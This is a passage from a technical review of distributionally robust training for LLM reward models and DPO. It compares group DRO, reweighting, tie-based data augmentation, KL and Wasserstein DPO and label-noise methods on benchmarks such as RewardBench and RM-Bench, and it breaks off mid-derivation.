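With a larger starting model, Mistral-7B, ERM had the highest average score on RewardBench, at 79.3%. Robust training averaged 77.6% at a radius of 0.1, 78.8% at 0.2 and 69.1% at 0.4. At 0.2, the reasoning score again rose, from 71.5% to 74.6%, and the hard chat score again fell, from 61.4% to 56.1%. These are also single runs, but the fall in hard chat appears in two models.

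A chi-squared set looked a little better on Gemma-2B, in a version of the experiment that left out one source of comparisons. The average rose from 73.0% for ERM to 74.5% at a radius of 0.2. However, another ERM run on the same reduced data scored 73.6%, so repeating ERM produced 0.6 points of the 1.5-point gain. At radii above 0.2, the average fell sharply, to 67.5% at 0.3 and 56.5% at 0.4.

At a chi-squared radius of 0.4, accuracy on code was between 18% and 26%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because the scores bunched together, the third sign of an excessive radius. A correct program and a buggy one can differ by a few characters, and the models used a number format with only two or three significant digits, so both programs could receive the same score. If the benchmark counts ties as errors, accuracy can fall well below 50%.

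### Groups defined by a shortcut

Hard chat contains many comparisons in which the worse answer looks better on the surface, so a reward model that relies on surface features does badly there. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (agreement with the user's opinions) among the features that models exploit. The training data often favors such features only mildly. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that annotators choose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time, and that reward models turn this into a strong preference for length.

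A developer can apply group DRO here by grouping comparisons according to whether the longer or the shorter answer won. For sycophancy, one group would contain the comparisons in which annotators preferred agreement, and the other those in which they preferred a correction. As of late 2026, no study seems to have compared group DRO with ERM on reward models using such groups, but a small example shows when group DRO should work.

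Suppose the better of two answers wins 80% of comparisons and the longer one wins 60%. This can happen because length sways the annotators, even if the better answer is the longer one in only half the pairs. A reward model that can see both quality and length then predicts that the better answer wins 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter. The same win rates can also occur when annotators ignore length but the better answer is the longer one in two-thirds of the pairs. The model then predicts 80% whether the better answer is longer or shorter, which is the correct figure without any influence of length.

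| Why longer answers win | ERM, better answer is longer | ERM, better answer is shorter | Group DRO, better answer is longer | Group DRO, better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length sways annotators | 86% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Longer answers tend to be better | 80% | 80% | 72% | 86% |

Group DRO completely removes the length bias when length sways the annotators, but it introduces a bias against length that ERM did not have when longer answers really are better. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the group losses, because ERM's loss on comparisons that the longer answer won is 0.38 in both, and its loss on the others is 0.64 or 0.69. Balancing the two groups has nearly the same effect as group DRO, so the length-balanced datasets that *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes as an early remedy also risk introducing a bias against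 length.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze how such biases arise. They study DPO with policies whose answer scores are linear in fixed features, which is mathematically the same as fitting a linear reward model. Let $\mu$ be the average difference in features between the chosen and rejected answers, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of that difference multiplied by its own transpose. As long as the scores stay small, training moves the weights by

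$$\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \Sigma^{-1} \mu.$$

Length can therefore gain weight either because chosen answers are longer on average or because length is correlated with quality. The two effects can cancel, as in the second row of the table. They cancel exactly if annotators ignore length and the other features fully capture quality, since logistic regression then recovers the true weights. A length bias thus persists only if annotators reward length or the model measures quality imperfectly and uses length as a proxy for what it misses. More data from the same source will not remove this bias, because extra examples reduce only the sampling error.

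### Reweighting real preference data

Wang and colleagues tested a fixed reweighting on a 9-billion-parameter reward model using RM-Bench, which rewrites each answer in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the richer style, in Hard ones the wrong answer does, and in Normal ones the styles match. Each pair of answers appears in every combination of styles, so the benchmark can separate style from content, which ordinary comparisons cannot do.

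Their method samples many slightly perturbed copies of the trained model and records how the loss on each training comparison covaries with the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. It uses these covariances to compute weights for the comparisons that should raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. About 5% of the comparisons received negative weights, so the developers swapped the labels on those comparisons and retrained the model. Averaged over five seeds, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and Normal accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. The overall score fell by only 0.4 points.

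The weakest part of the benchmark gained 14 points, which is a large success by the worst-group standard. But the model became slightly worse on the Normal comparisons, which test content with the style held equal. It relied less on style without becoming better at recognizing a good answer. The gain also came partly from tuning, because the weights were based on the losses on RM-Bench itself.

The side effects resemble the second row of the table. On harmless requests that sound risky, where a full answer should beat a short refusal, accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2% because the reweighting had trained the model to give less credit to length. When Wang and colleagues used weights based on length alone, the correction went too far. Hard accuracy ended above Easy accuracy, and the RewardBench 2 score fell much more. Defining groups only by length would probably cause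 the same problem.

The method closest to DRO in this area is *DynaCF* (2026), which reweights training examples according to how sensitive the reward model is to counterfactual versions of the chosen answer. With Qwen3 models, it beat standard training on RM-Bench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, with the clearest gains on hard and safety comparisons. The weights depend on sensitivity to a shortcut, not on the size of the loss, so the result supports targeted reweighting more than it supports DRO.

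### Group-invariant learning

When nobody has labeled the groups, an algorithm can try to find them. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) did this while training the policy with reinforcement learning, not while training the reward model. A small classifier divides the policy's answers into two groups so that their average rewards differ as much as possible. The policy then maximizes the average reward minus a penalty on the variance between the groups, and the two steps alternate. The researchers report better results than ordinary reinforcement learning in a general assistant and in summarization.

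This objective is related to group DRO but can behave differently. Suppose two groups have average rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. Lowering the better group to 0.6 does not improve the group DRO objective, because the worst group's reward is unchanged. But it reduces the variance from 0.04 to zero, so with a penalty coefficient above 5, the variance-penalized objective improves even though neither group benefits. The inferred groups also depend on the reward model's scores. If that model overrates long answers in both groups, comparing the groups does not reveal the error.

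*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* applies invariance to the reward model itself. Here a group is a set of transformations, such as changes of length or tone, and the method compares answers using a similarity measure averaged over those transformations. The developer has to know which changes should not affect quality, and this information distinguishes the two rows of the table.

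### Changing the data instead

New comparisons can supply that information directly. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in length or another shortcut. A tie that differs in length adds to the length entry of $\Sigma$ and nothing to $\mu$. If length and quality are uncorrelated and each pair differs equally in length, adding one tie per ordinary comparison halves the weight on length and leaves the weight on quality unchanged. Ties do no harm where longer answers really are better and the model already ignores length. Group DRO cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality, because it only reweights comparisons that either could explain. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) reduced reliance on shortcuts by similar amounts with fewer ties by selecting the most useful ones.

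*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal approaches into those that weaken the influence of shortcuts and those that strengthen the influence of real quality. RRM, a 2024 method, does the first by adding comparisons with answers written for other prompts, so that a polished answer to the wrong question loses. Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, does both.

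Crome asks a language model which attributes make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance, and has it rewrite answers to improve or damage one attribute at a time. The better version wins each new comparison. To weaken shortcuts, Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. The loss for a tie with score gap $m$ is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

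which is smallest at $m = 0$. Before training, Crome keeps only the new comparisons on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong. That filter emphasizes hard examples much as DRO does, but a language model has created the examples for a known purpose, so fewer of them should be hard merely because of a labeling mistake.

Both kinds of study report RewardBench results for Bradley–Terry reward models. The table gives the change from ordinary training, in points.

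| Method | Starting model | Change in average | Change in hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation DRO, radius 0.2 | Gemma-2B | +0.6 | −2.5 |
| Total variation DRO, radius 0.2 | Mistral-7B | −0.5 | −5.3 |
| RRM | Gemma-2-2B | +1.4 | +11.1 |
| RRM | Qwen2.5-7B | +5.5 | +13.4 |
| RRM | Gemma-2-9B | +4.3 | +10.3 |
| Crome | Gemma-2-2B | +6.9 | +15.4 |
| Crome | Qwen2.5-7B | +8.1 | +12.4 |
| Crome | Gemma-2-9B | +6.3 | +7.0 |

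Training on changed data worked clearly better than DRO, and the difference is largest on hard chat, where DRO consistently lowered scores. The comparison is not controlled, because the studies used different training sets and some of the ordinary models in Srivastava and colleagues' study had low scores, which left more room for improvement. Crome also draws on the knowledge of a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its gain on Gemma-2-9B was 4.5 points instead of 6.6 when it used a weaker open model in that role and a related type of reward model that compares two answers at once. So the quality of the rewrites explains part of the gain, though not most of it.

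A developer who knows of a specific shortcut should therefore try adding ties or targeted rewrites to the training data before trying DRO. The two approaches can also be combined, and testing group DRO on data that already contain ties would be informative.

### Why a more accurate reward model may not help the policy

Accuracy averages over pairs of answers, but training pushes a policy toward the answers with the highest scores. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers. One reward model ranks the worst answer first and the other 99 in the correct order. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98%, yet best-of-100 sampling always returns the worst answer. Another model ranks the best answer first and orders the rest at random. Its accuracy is only about 51%, but sampling with it always returns the best answer.

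Real cases are milder, but Shang and colleagues' experiments and three studies that *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites also found that more accurate reward models did not reliably produce stronger policies. *RewardBench 2* found that PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, produced similarly good policies with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on that benchmark. If that pattern holds for the original RewardBench, a gain of 0.6 points would make no visible difference to the policy.

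Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *SoliReward* (2025) compared two similarly accurate reward models for video generation, one of which was also trained on ties, or pairs of equal quality. The model trained with ties led to better videos after reinforcement learning. The other gave widely different scores to samples of similar quality, so the policy was strongly pushed to prefer some samples over others that were about as good. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect this problem because they leave out ties. Reweighting doesn't correct it either unless the training data include ties.

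Best-of-N results come closer to measuring what a developer wants. Srivastava and colleagues drew 32 answers to each of 2,985 prompts, took the answer each reward model scored highest, and had GPT-4 compare them. Crome's answer won 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's won 21.9%; the rest were ties. With four answers per prompt, the figures were 28.1% and 13.9%, so Crome's advantage grew with the number of answers. The robust reward models have no equivalent result because Mandal and colleagues paired each one with a robust version of PPO at the same radius, so the reward model's own contribution is unknown.

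## Direct preference optimization when preferences or prompts shift

DPO has no separate reward model, so a robust objective acts directly on the model that answers users. Three robust versions need no group labels: KL DPO and Wasserstein DPO, which Xu and colleagues developed for changes in what people prefer, and total variation DPO, which Mandal and colleagues developed for changes in what people ask. All three beat plain DPO on most of their published tests, but in several of them the plain DPO model may simply have been badly trained. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents Dr. DPO, which uses DRO for the separate problem of wrong preference labels.

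### The algorithms

KL DPO weights each pair in a batch in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\gamma}$, where $\ell_i$ is its DPO loss and $\gamma$ is the temperature. These are the worst-case weights derived earlier for a KL set, except that the temperature is fixed instead of the radius. Xu and colleagues collect the losses from all GPUs before computing the weights.

Wasserstein DPO adds the gradient penalty described earlier, which Xu and colleagues compute with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. Let $h$ be the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, so that $\ell = -\log\sigma(\beta h)$. In practice, they minimize the average of

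$$\ell_i + \rho\,\|\nabla_z \ell_i\|^2, \qquad \|\nabla_z \ell_i\| = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_i)\,\|\nabla_z h_i\|.$$

In theory, the penalty uses the square root of the average squared gradient, which is noisy when each GPU holds only a few pairs. Xu and colleagues drop the square root because $\sqrt{x} < x$ when $x$ is above 1. In their Llama experiments $\beta$ is 0.01, so at the start of training the squared gradient exceeds 1 only if $\nabla_z h$ has a norm above 200. If the norm is smaller, the penalty is weaker than the theoretical one for the same radius. Because the penalty also requires a second gradient computation, they left Wasserstein DPO out of their largest experiment.

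Total variation DPO uses the same batch update as Mandal and colleagues' reward models, with the DPO loss in place of the reward-model loss.

Not all of the methods cover the shifts they were designed for. KL DPO reweights the training data, and reweighting covers a change in preferences only where the labels already disagree. The penalty in Wasserstein DPO protects against small changes in the vectors that represent the text, but it does not change any labels, so the shift it covers is closer to a change in wording than to a change in preferences.

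### How quickly the robust versions learn

Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for policies whose answer scores are linear in fixed features. They assume that the pairs vary in every feature direction under every distribution in the ambiguity set. With $n$ pairs, the trained parameters differ from those that unlimited data would give by at most order $n^{-1/4}$ for KL and Wasserstein DPO, and $n^{-1/2}$ for plain DPO. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for plain DPO.

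The bounds measure distances to different targets, so they do not show that plain DPO copes better with a shift. Plain DPO approaches the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training distribution, and robust DPO approaches those with the lowest worst-case loss. In the earlier two-group example, ERM approaches a prediction of 0.75. If half of future users belong to group B, the best single prediction is 0.55, and more data from the old population will not bring ERM closer to it.

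The slower rate also comes partly from the proof, which first shows that the measured worst-case loss is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the true one. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the minimum, so an error of $1/\sqrt n$ in the loss allows an error of $n^{-1/4}$ in the parameters. For plain DPO, Xu and colleagues avoid this drop in precision by bounding the gradient directly.

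A more practical weakness of the KL bound is that it contains a factor of the form $e^{L/\gamma}$, where $L$ is the largest possible loss. Even if $L$ is only 0.693, this factor is about $10^{60}$ at $\gamma = 0.005$, a temperature that Xu and colleagues use. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at that temperature for a dataset of any realistic size.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, obtain the faster rate for a different algorithm. They start from REBEL, which works in rounds. The current policy $\pi_t$ writes two answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to match the difference in scores, $\Delta r$. The loss for a pair is

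$$\left(\frac1s\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right] - \Delta r\right)^2,$$

where $s$ controls how far the policy moves in a round. Robust REBEL applies a Wasserstein penalty, KL weights or chi-squared weights to these squared errors.

For the Wasserstein and KL versions, Sahu and Wells prove that the parameter error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. This matches the rate for plain DPO. They conjecture the same rate for chi-squared sets. In the introduction they say the result extends to KL and Wasserstein DPO, but in the conclusion they call a similar analysis for DPO a conjecture, so that case is best regarded as open.

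They also found a gap in Xu and colleagues' proofs, which use a concentration inequality that requires parameters fixed in advance but apply it to parameters learned from the data. With an added logarithmic factor and an explicit dependence on $d$, their own proof of the slower rate for robust REBEL fills this gap, so the $n^{-1/4}$ rate probably holds for robust DPO as well.

Sahu and Wells conclude that making REBEL robust does not slow its statistical convergence, but this does not establish that the robust target suits future users. The choice of loss also changes which pairs count as hard. At the start of each round, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $(\Delta r)^2$, so KL weights initially favor the pairs with the largest reward differences. These are the clearest comparisons if the reward model is right, but its worst mistakes if it is wrong.

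### Tests that change the preferences

The most controlled experiment uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a classifier that scores text for emotions. Xu and colleagues had GPT-2 write two completions from the first four tokens of each text. They drew preference labels from a Bradley–Terry model whose reward was 90% fear and 10% anger. After training, they shifted the mixture step by step toward anger. Plain DPO did best near the training mixture, but its performance fell steeply as the weight on anger grew. KL and Wasserstein DPO stayed roughly level and overtook it.

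This design suits KL DPO well. The emotion scores lie between 0 and 1, so even the clearest comparison favors the higher-scoring answer only 73% of the time. Many labels therefore contradict the training reward, and the adversary can simulate other preferences by giving those labels more weight. Switching the reward completely from fear to anger multiplies the probability of any label by at most 2.7.

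However, testing on many mixtures provides less evidence than it seems to. When the reward is a weighted average, a model's expected score at a weight of $\alpha$ on anger is $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)F$, where $A$ and $F$ are its average anger and fear scores. Each method's results therefore lie on a straight line determined by $A$ and $F$. Suppose plain DPO reaches $F = 0.6$ and $A = 0.1$, and a robust method reaches $F = 0.4$ and $A = 0.35$. The robust method scores lower at the training mixture (0.40 versus 0.55) but higher once the weight on anger exceeds about 0.44.

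Plain DPO might produce a similarly flat line if the model had moved less far toward fear. Training with a larger $\beta$ or for fewer steps would limit that movement, so those are the baselines to add. Memorization is a less likely explanation, because KL and Wasserstein DPO still did modestly better than plain DPO when Sahu and Wells repeated the experiment with fresh pairs in each of 40 rounds. Chi-squared REBEL was the most stable method overall.

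A second experiment uses ArmoRM, a reward model that rates answers on 19 objectives. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for four epochs on preferences from an equal mixture of two objectives, then measured five objectives separately. They repeated this with three different training mixtures, and in each case both robust methods beat plain DPO on all five.

The result in the third case is suspiciously good. The training mixture combined correctness and helpfulness, which were also two of the five test objectives. Plain DPO scored lower on both, so it also scored lower on their average, which is the reward that produced the training labels. It therefore lost on the preferences it was trained to satisfy, even without a shift. Four epochs may have been too many, because the same base model did best with plain DPO after two in the benchmark experiment below.

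Sahu and Wells also tested a change of both prompts and preferences. They trained on prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset with ArmoRM's preferences and tested on human choices from HH-RLHF, a separate collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A model scored a win on a pair if training had raised the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With Llama-1B, the win rate was 72.1% for plain DPO, 73.5% for Wasserstein DPO, 74.1% for KL DPO, 73.8% for plain REBEL and 77.3% for chi-squared REBEL. With Llama-8B, the win rates were 72.9%, 74.2%, 75.4%, 75.0% and 78.0%, in the same order.

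Each figure has a reported uncertainty of 1.1 to 1.6 points, so no single gain for robust DPO is convincing. But the robust version scored higher than its plain counterpart in all ten comparisons, which makes a small benefit plausible. The measure is based on how likely the models are to produce existing answers, so it doesn't establish that people would prefer new answers the models write.

### General benchmarks and over-trained baselines

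The largest reported gains are on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks for abilities such as following instructions and solving math problems. Xu and colleagues generated ten answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt and used the ones ArmoRM rated best and worst as a preference pair. They trained the robust models for two epochs. The table shows scores on the three benchmarks that changed most.

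| Model | Method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO, stopped at epoch 2 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| | KL DPO, $\gamma = 0.05$ | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| | Wasserstein DPO, $\rho = 0.01$ | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO, epoch not stated | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| | KL DPO, $\gamma = 0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| | Wasserstein DPO, $\rho = 0.005$ | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
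| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO, stopped at epoch 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| | KL DPO, $\gamma = 0.005$ | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| | KL DPO, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

These benchmarks are a poor test of preference shift. A math problem has the same answer whatever users prefer, and an instruction to use a certain format is either followed or not. The benchmarks mainly measure how much of the original model's ability remains after preference training.

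By that measure, plain DPO seriously damaged the 8B model. Its math score was 0.03, below the 1B model's 0.08 with the same method. In algebra, the 8B model solved 4% of the problems after plain DPO and 42–44% after KL DPO, while the 1B model solved 14% after plain DPO. There is no reason to expect a robust objective to teach an 8B model that much algebra from ArmoRM's preferences, so KL DPO probably preserved an ability that plain DPO suppressed. The comparison lacks scores for the original instruction-tuned models, which would show whether this is right.

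The 1B and 8B baselines are labeled as early-stopped, which only partly answers the objection. Epoch 2 is the earliest checkpoint in the results, and the 8B model's instruction following fell from 0.62 at epoch 2 to 0.53 at epoch 4, so an earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate might have done better. For the 3B model, where instruction following rose most, Xu and colleagues say only that they matched training durations in a similar way.

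KL DPO also lowered the 8B model's multistep reasoning score by 8 to 10 points, almost entirely because of puzzles about where objects are and how to assign people to teams. The model scored 0.24 to 0.28 on these two tasks, no better than the 1B model with plain DPO. The drop is hard to explain as a tradeoff for robustness to new preferences, since these questions also have fixed answers.

### Training on the worst pair in the batch

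The temperature of 0.005 may explain both the gains and the losses. When $\beta = 0.01$, raising $h$ by 1 near the start of training lowers a pair's loss by about 0.005, which at this temperature divides the pair's weight by about $e$. A loss difference of 0.05 changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000.

The next table shows how this affects a batch of 128 pairs, the size used in these experiments, if the losses are normally distributed. The effective number of pairs is $1/\sum_i q_i^2$, as before.

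| Standard deviation of the losses | Equivalent spread in $h$ | Effective pairs, $\gamma = 0.1$ | Effective pairs, $\gamma = 0.05$ | Effective pairs, $\gamma = 0.005$ | Weight on the worst pair, $\gamma = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 128 | 127 | 54 | 6% |
| 0.025 | 5 | 120 | 101 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 54 | 12 | 1.0 | over 99% |

A spread of 5 in $h$ is small for long answers. With two answers of 300 tokens each, an average change in log-probability of less than 0.01 per token is enough to produce it. Once the model has learned anything substantial, KL DPO at this temperature will therefore tend to train on only one or two pairs per batch.

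This resembles very cautious training. As soon as the model improves on the worst pair, another pair becomes the worst, so the losses stay close together. They are equal at the starting model, and if the pairs conflict, the policy may never move far from it. Staying close would preserve mathematical ability without specifically protecting against changed preferences. Developers can check for this by measuring each trained model's KL divergence from the reference model and comparing KL DPO with a plain DPO checkpoint at the same distance. They should also record the effective number of pairs during training, because it can't be inferred from the temperature alone.

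The 1B experiments used temperatures of 0.05 and 0.1, which leave meaningful weight on many more pairs. At these temperatures, KL DPO improved instruction following by 5 to 8 points over the early-stopped baseline, and its other scores changed by 3 points at most. This is better evidence for moderate reweighting than the larger gains at a temperature of 0.005.

### Gains on the training distribution

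Mandal and colleagues trained total variation DPO for one epoch on the same 400,000 comparisons they used for their reward models, with $\beta = 0.1$. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback, the training source, and on two datasets from other sources. Of the two models, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, only Gemma-2B has reported errors, which are below 0.3 points up to a radius of 0.2 and reach 2.6 points at larger radii.

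| Radius | Gemma, training source | Gemma, HHH-Alignment | Gemma, MT-Bench | Mistral, training source | Mistral, HHH-Alignment | Mistral, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 72.2 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
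| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

On MT-Bench, Gemma gains 3.3 points at a radius of 0.4, well above the reported error of 0.9. Mistral gains at least as much on both outside sets at that radius. Taken alone, these gains look like clear evidence of robustness to new prompts.

The columns for the training source cast doubt on that reading. Plain DPO minimizes the average loss on this distribution, so a method that guards against other distributions should normally do slightly worse on it. Instead, Gemma's accuracy rises at every step, from 60.9% to 64.5% at a radius of 1.0, where all the weight goes to the hardest pair in the batch. With 400,000 comparisons, protection against sampling noise is unlikely to account for a 3.6-point gain, which leaves three main explanations.

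The first is an underfitted baseline. A plain reward model built on the same Gemma-2B reached 76.5% on this test set, 15.6 points above plain DPO. This suggests that the comparisons contain far more usable information than plain DPO extracted. The reward model had two epochs and a separate scoring layer, which may account for some of the gap but probably not all of it. If plain DPO stopped well short of its best average loss, almost any change that speeds up learning would help on every test set.

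Reweighting may also increase the effective step size. Gradients from many pairs partly cancel when averaged, while the gradient of a single hard pair keeps its full size. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients, which removes some of this difference, but the policy could still end up further from the reference model.

Distance from the reference model matters because of how Mandal and colleagues appear to measure accuracy. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, they count a comparison as correct when the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability. If they did the same for DPO, the score depends on $h$ plus the reference model's log-odds, although DPO trains only $h$. If the reference model favors the rejected answer by 20 in log-probability, the comparison counts as wrong until $h$ exceeds 20, and by then the DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ is already down to 0.13. A model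 that moves further from the reference can therefore score higher even if $h$ orders the pairs no better. In a separate run on 20,000 comparisons, plain DPO scored 13.2% on RewardBench's math pairs, far below chance, which suggests that the starting model's probabilities largely determine the score.

The remaining explanation is that the model learns more from hard pairs. Easy pairs may add little after the first few thousand, while hard ones keep correcting mistakes. If so, reweighting would have a real advantage in learning speed, but plain DPO might reach the same performance with more training.

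One set of runs could separate the three:

1. Tune plain DPO's learning rate, $\beta$ and number of epochs for held-out accuracy on the training source. If it reaches about 64.5%, the original baseline was underfitted.

2. Compute the adversary's weights for each batch, then shuffle them among the pairs. This keeps the effective number of pairs the same but removes the focus on hard ones. If shuffled weights give the same gain, hard pairs are not the reason for it.

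3. Compare all the models at equal KL divergence from the reference model, and measure accuracy by $h$ as well as by raw probability. A gain that disappears here came from moving further.

4. Plot accuracy on each outside set against accuracy on the training source for every run. If the robust models lie on the same curve as plain DPO, they are better trained but no more robust. If they lie above it, they handle the shift better than their ordinary accuracy predicts.

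## Training when preference labels are wrong or uncertain

Worst-case weighting gives more weight to the pairs with the highest losses, whether they come from users the model serves badly or from annotators who clicked the wrong answer. These pairs need more weight to guard against a change of users but less to guard against wrong labels.

The earlier batch had losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0. If the last pair is mislabeled, KL weights at a temperature of 1 give that error 62% of the total weight. Reversing the sign, so that each weight is proportional to $e^{-\ell}$ instead of $e^{\ell}$, reduces its share to 6%. But if the last pair records the honest choice of someone in a minority, the reversed weights nearly remove that person's preference from the update. The loss is 2.0 in both cases, so a developer can't use it to choose between the two weightings.

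### Outliers in worst-case training

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. CVaR and chi-squared DRO had lower accuracy than ERM, both on average and in the worst demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. They then removed the 1,000 training examples that ERM fitted worst, about a fifth of the data, and both DRO methods became stable. The remaining data may have been easier, so their next test is more informative. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ERM got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods got substantially worse.

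Their remedy, DORO, drops the fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it would drop the last pair in the batch above, and CVaR over the worst half would fall from 1.30 to 0.53. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes this kind of trimming as an "optimistic" layer on top of a pessimistic method. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

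| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with trimming | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Trimming helped in all six comparisons, though only three of the gains (both of those on COMPAS and the CVaR gain on CelebA) clearly exceed the reported uncertainty. The right amount of trimming is also hard to find. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked when DORO dropped 0.5% of the examples and fell when it dropped many more. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of that dataset, so heavier trimming could remove the people DRO is supposed to protect. Because the algorithm rounds down the number of examples to drop, a setting of 0.5% drops nothing in batches smaller than 200.

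*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that DORO has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from data with outliers. One weakness is that DORO uses the current model's losses to identify examples that look wrong. Every pair has the same loss at the start of a DPO run, so the first choices of which pairs to discard would be arbitrary. If the model started to learn the wrong answer, DORO would discard the pairs that could correct it.

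### What Dr. DPO optimizes

Wu and colleagues argue that plain DPO contains a DRO problem. They treat the KL penalty in RLHF as a limit $\eta$ on the policy's distance from the reference model. When $\eta$ is small, $\beta \approx \sqrt{V/(2\eta)}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward under the reference model, so a smaller $\beta$ corresponds to a larger $\eta$.

The algebra matches that of a KL ambiguity set, but in DRO an adversary picks the distribution that hurts the model most, while here training shifts the policy's own distribution to raise its reward. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that DPO protects against a worst case. Wu and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ fell as they added more low-quality text to the reference model's training data, but a simpler explanation is that a policy should move further from a bad starting point.

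For wrong labels, they propose Dr. DPO, which minimizes

$$-\beta' \log\Big(\frac1n \sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss and $\beta'$ is a temperature with a default of 1. They derive it by choosing the distribution that maximizes the log-likelihood, $-\ell_i$, and they call this the worst case. But a high likelihood means a low loss, so it is the best case. Each pair's weight is proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$, the reversed weighting from the opening example. Despite its name, Dr. DPO is the optimistic counterpart of worst-case training. Their own two-pair example confirms this: with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 and $\beta' = 0.1$, nearly all the weight goes to the pair with the lower loss. The same sign problem affects their theorem about the loss under an ideal distribution. It limits how high the likelihood can be, which places no ceiling on the loss.

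Optimism is still a sensible response to random mistakes. The quantity $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability $p$ that the policy assigns to the recorded choice, so at $\beta' = 1$ Dr. DPO maximizes the average of $p$. If annotators flip a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, that average becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p,$$

where $p$ now refers to the correct label. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the same policy maximizes both expressions. With enough data, random flips therefore don't change what Dr. DPO learns, and the developer doesn't need to know how common they are.

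### A loss corrected for the error rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that the flip rate is known. Let $m = \beta h$ be the margin in favor of the recorded answer and $\ell(m)$ its logistic loss. Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, their loss can take two forms:

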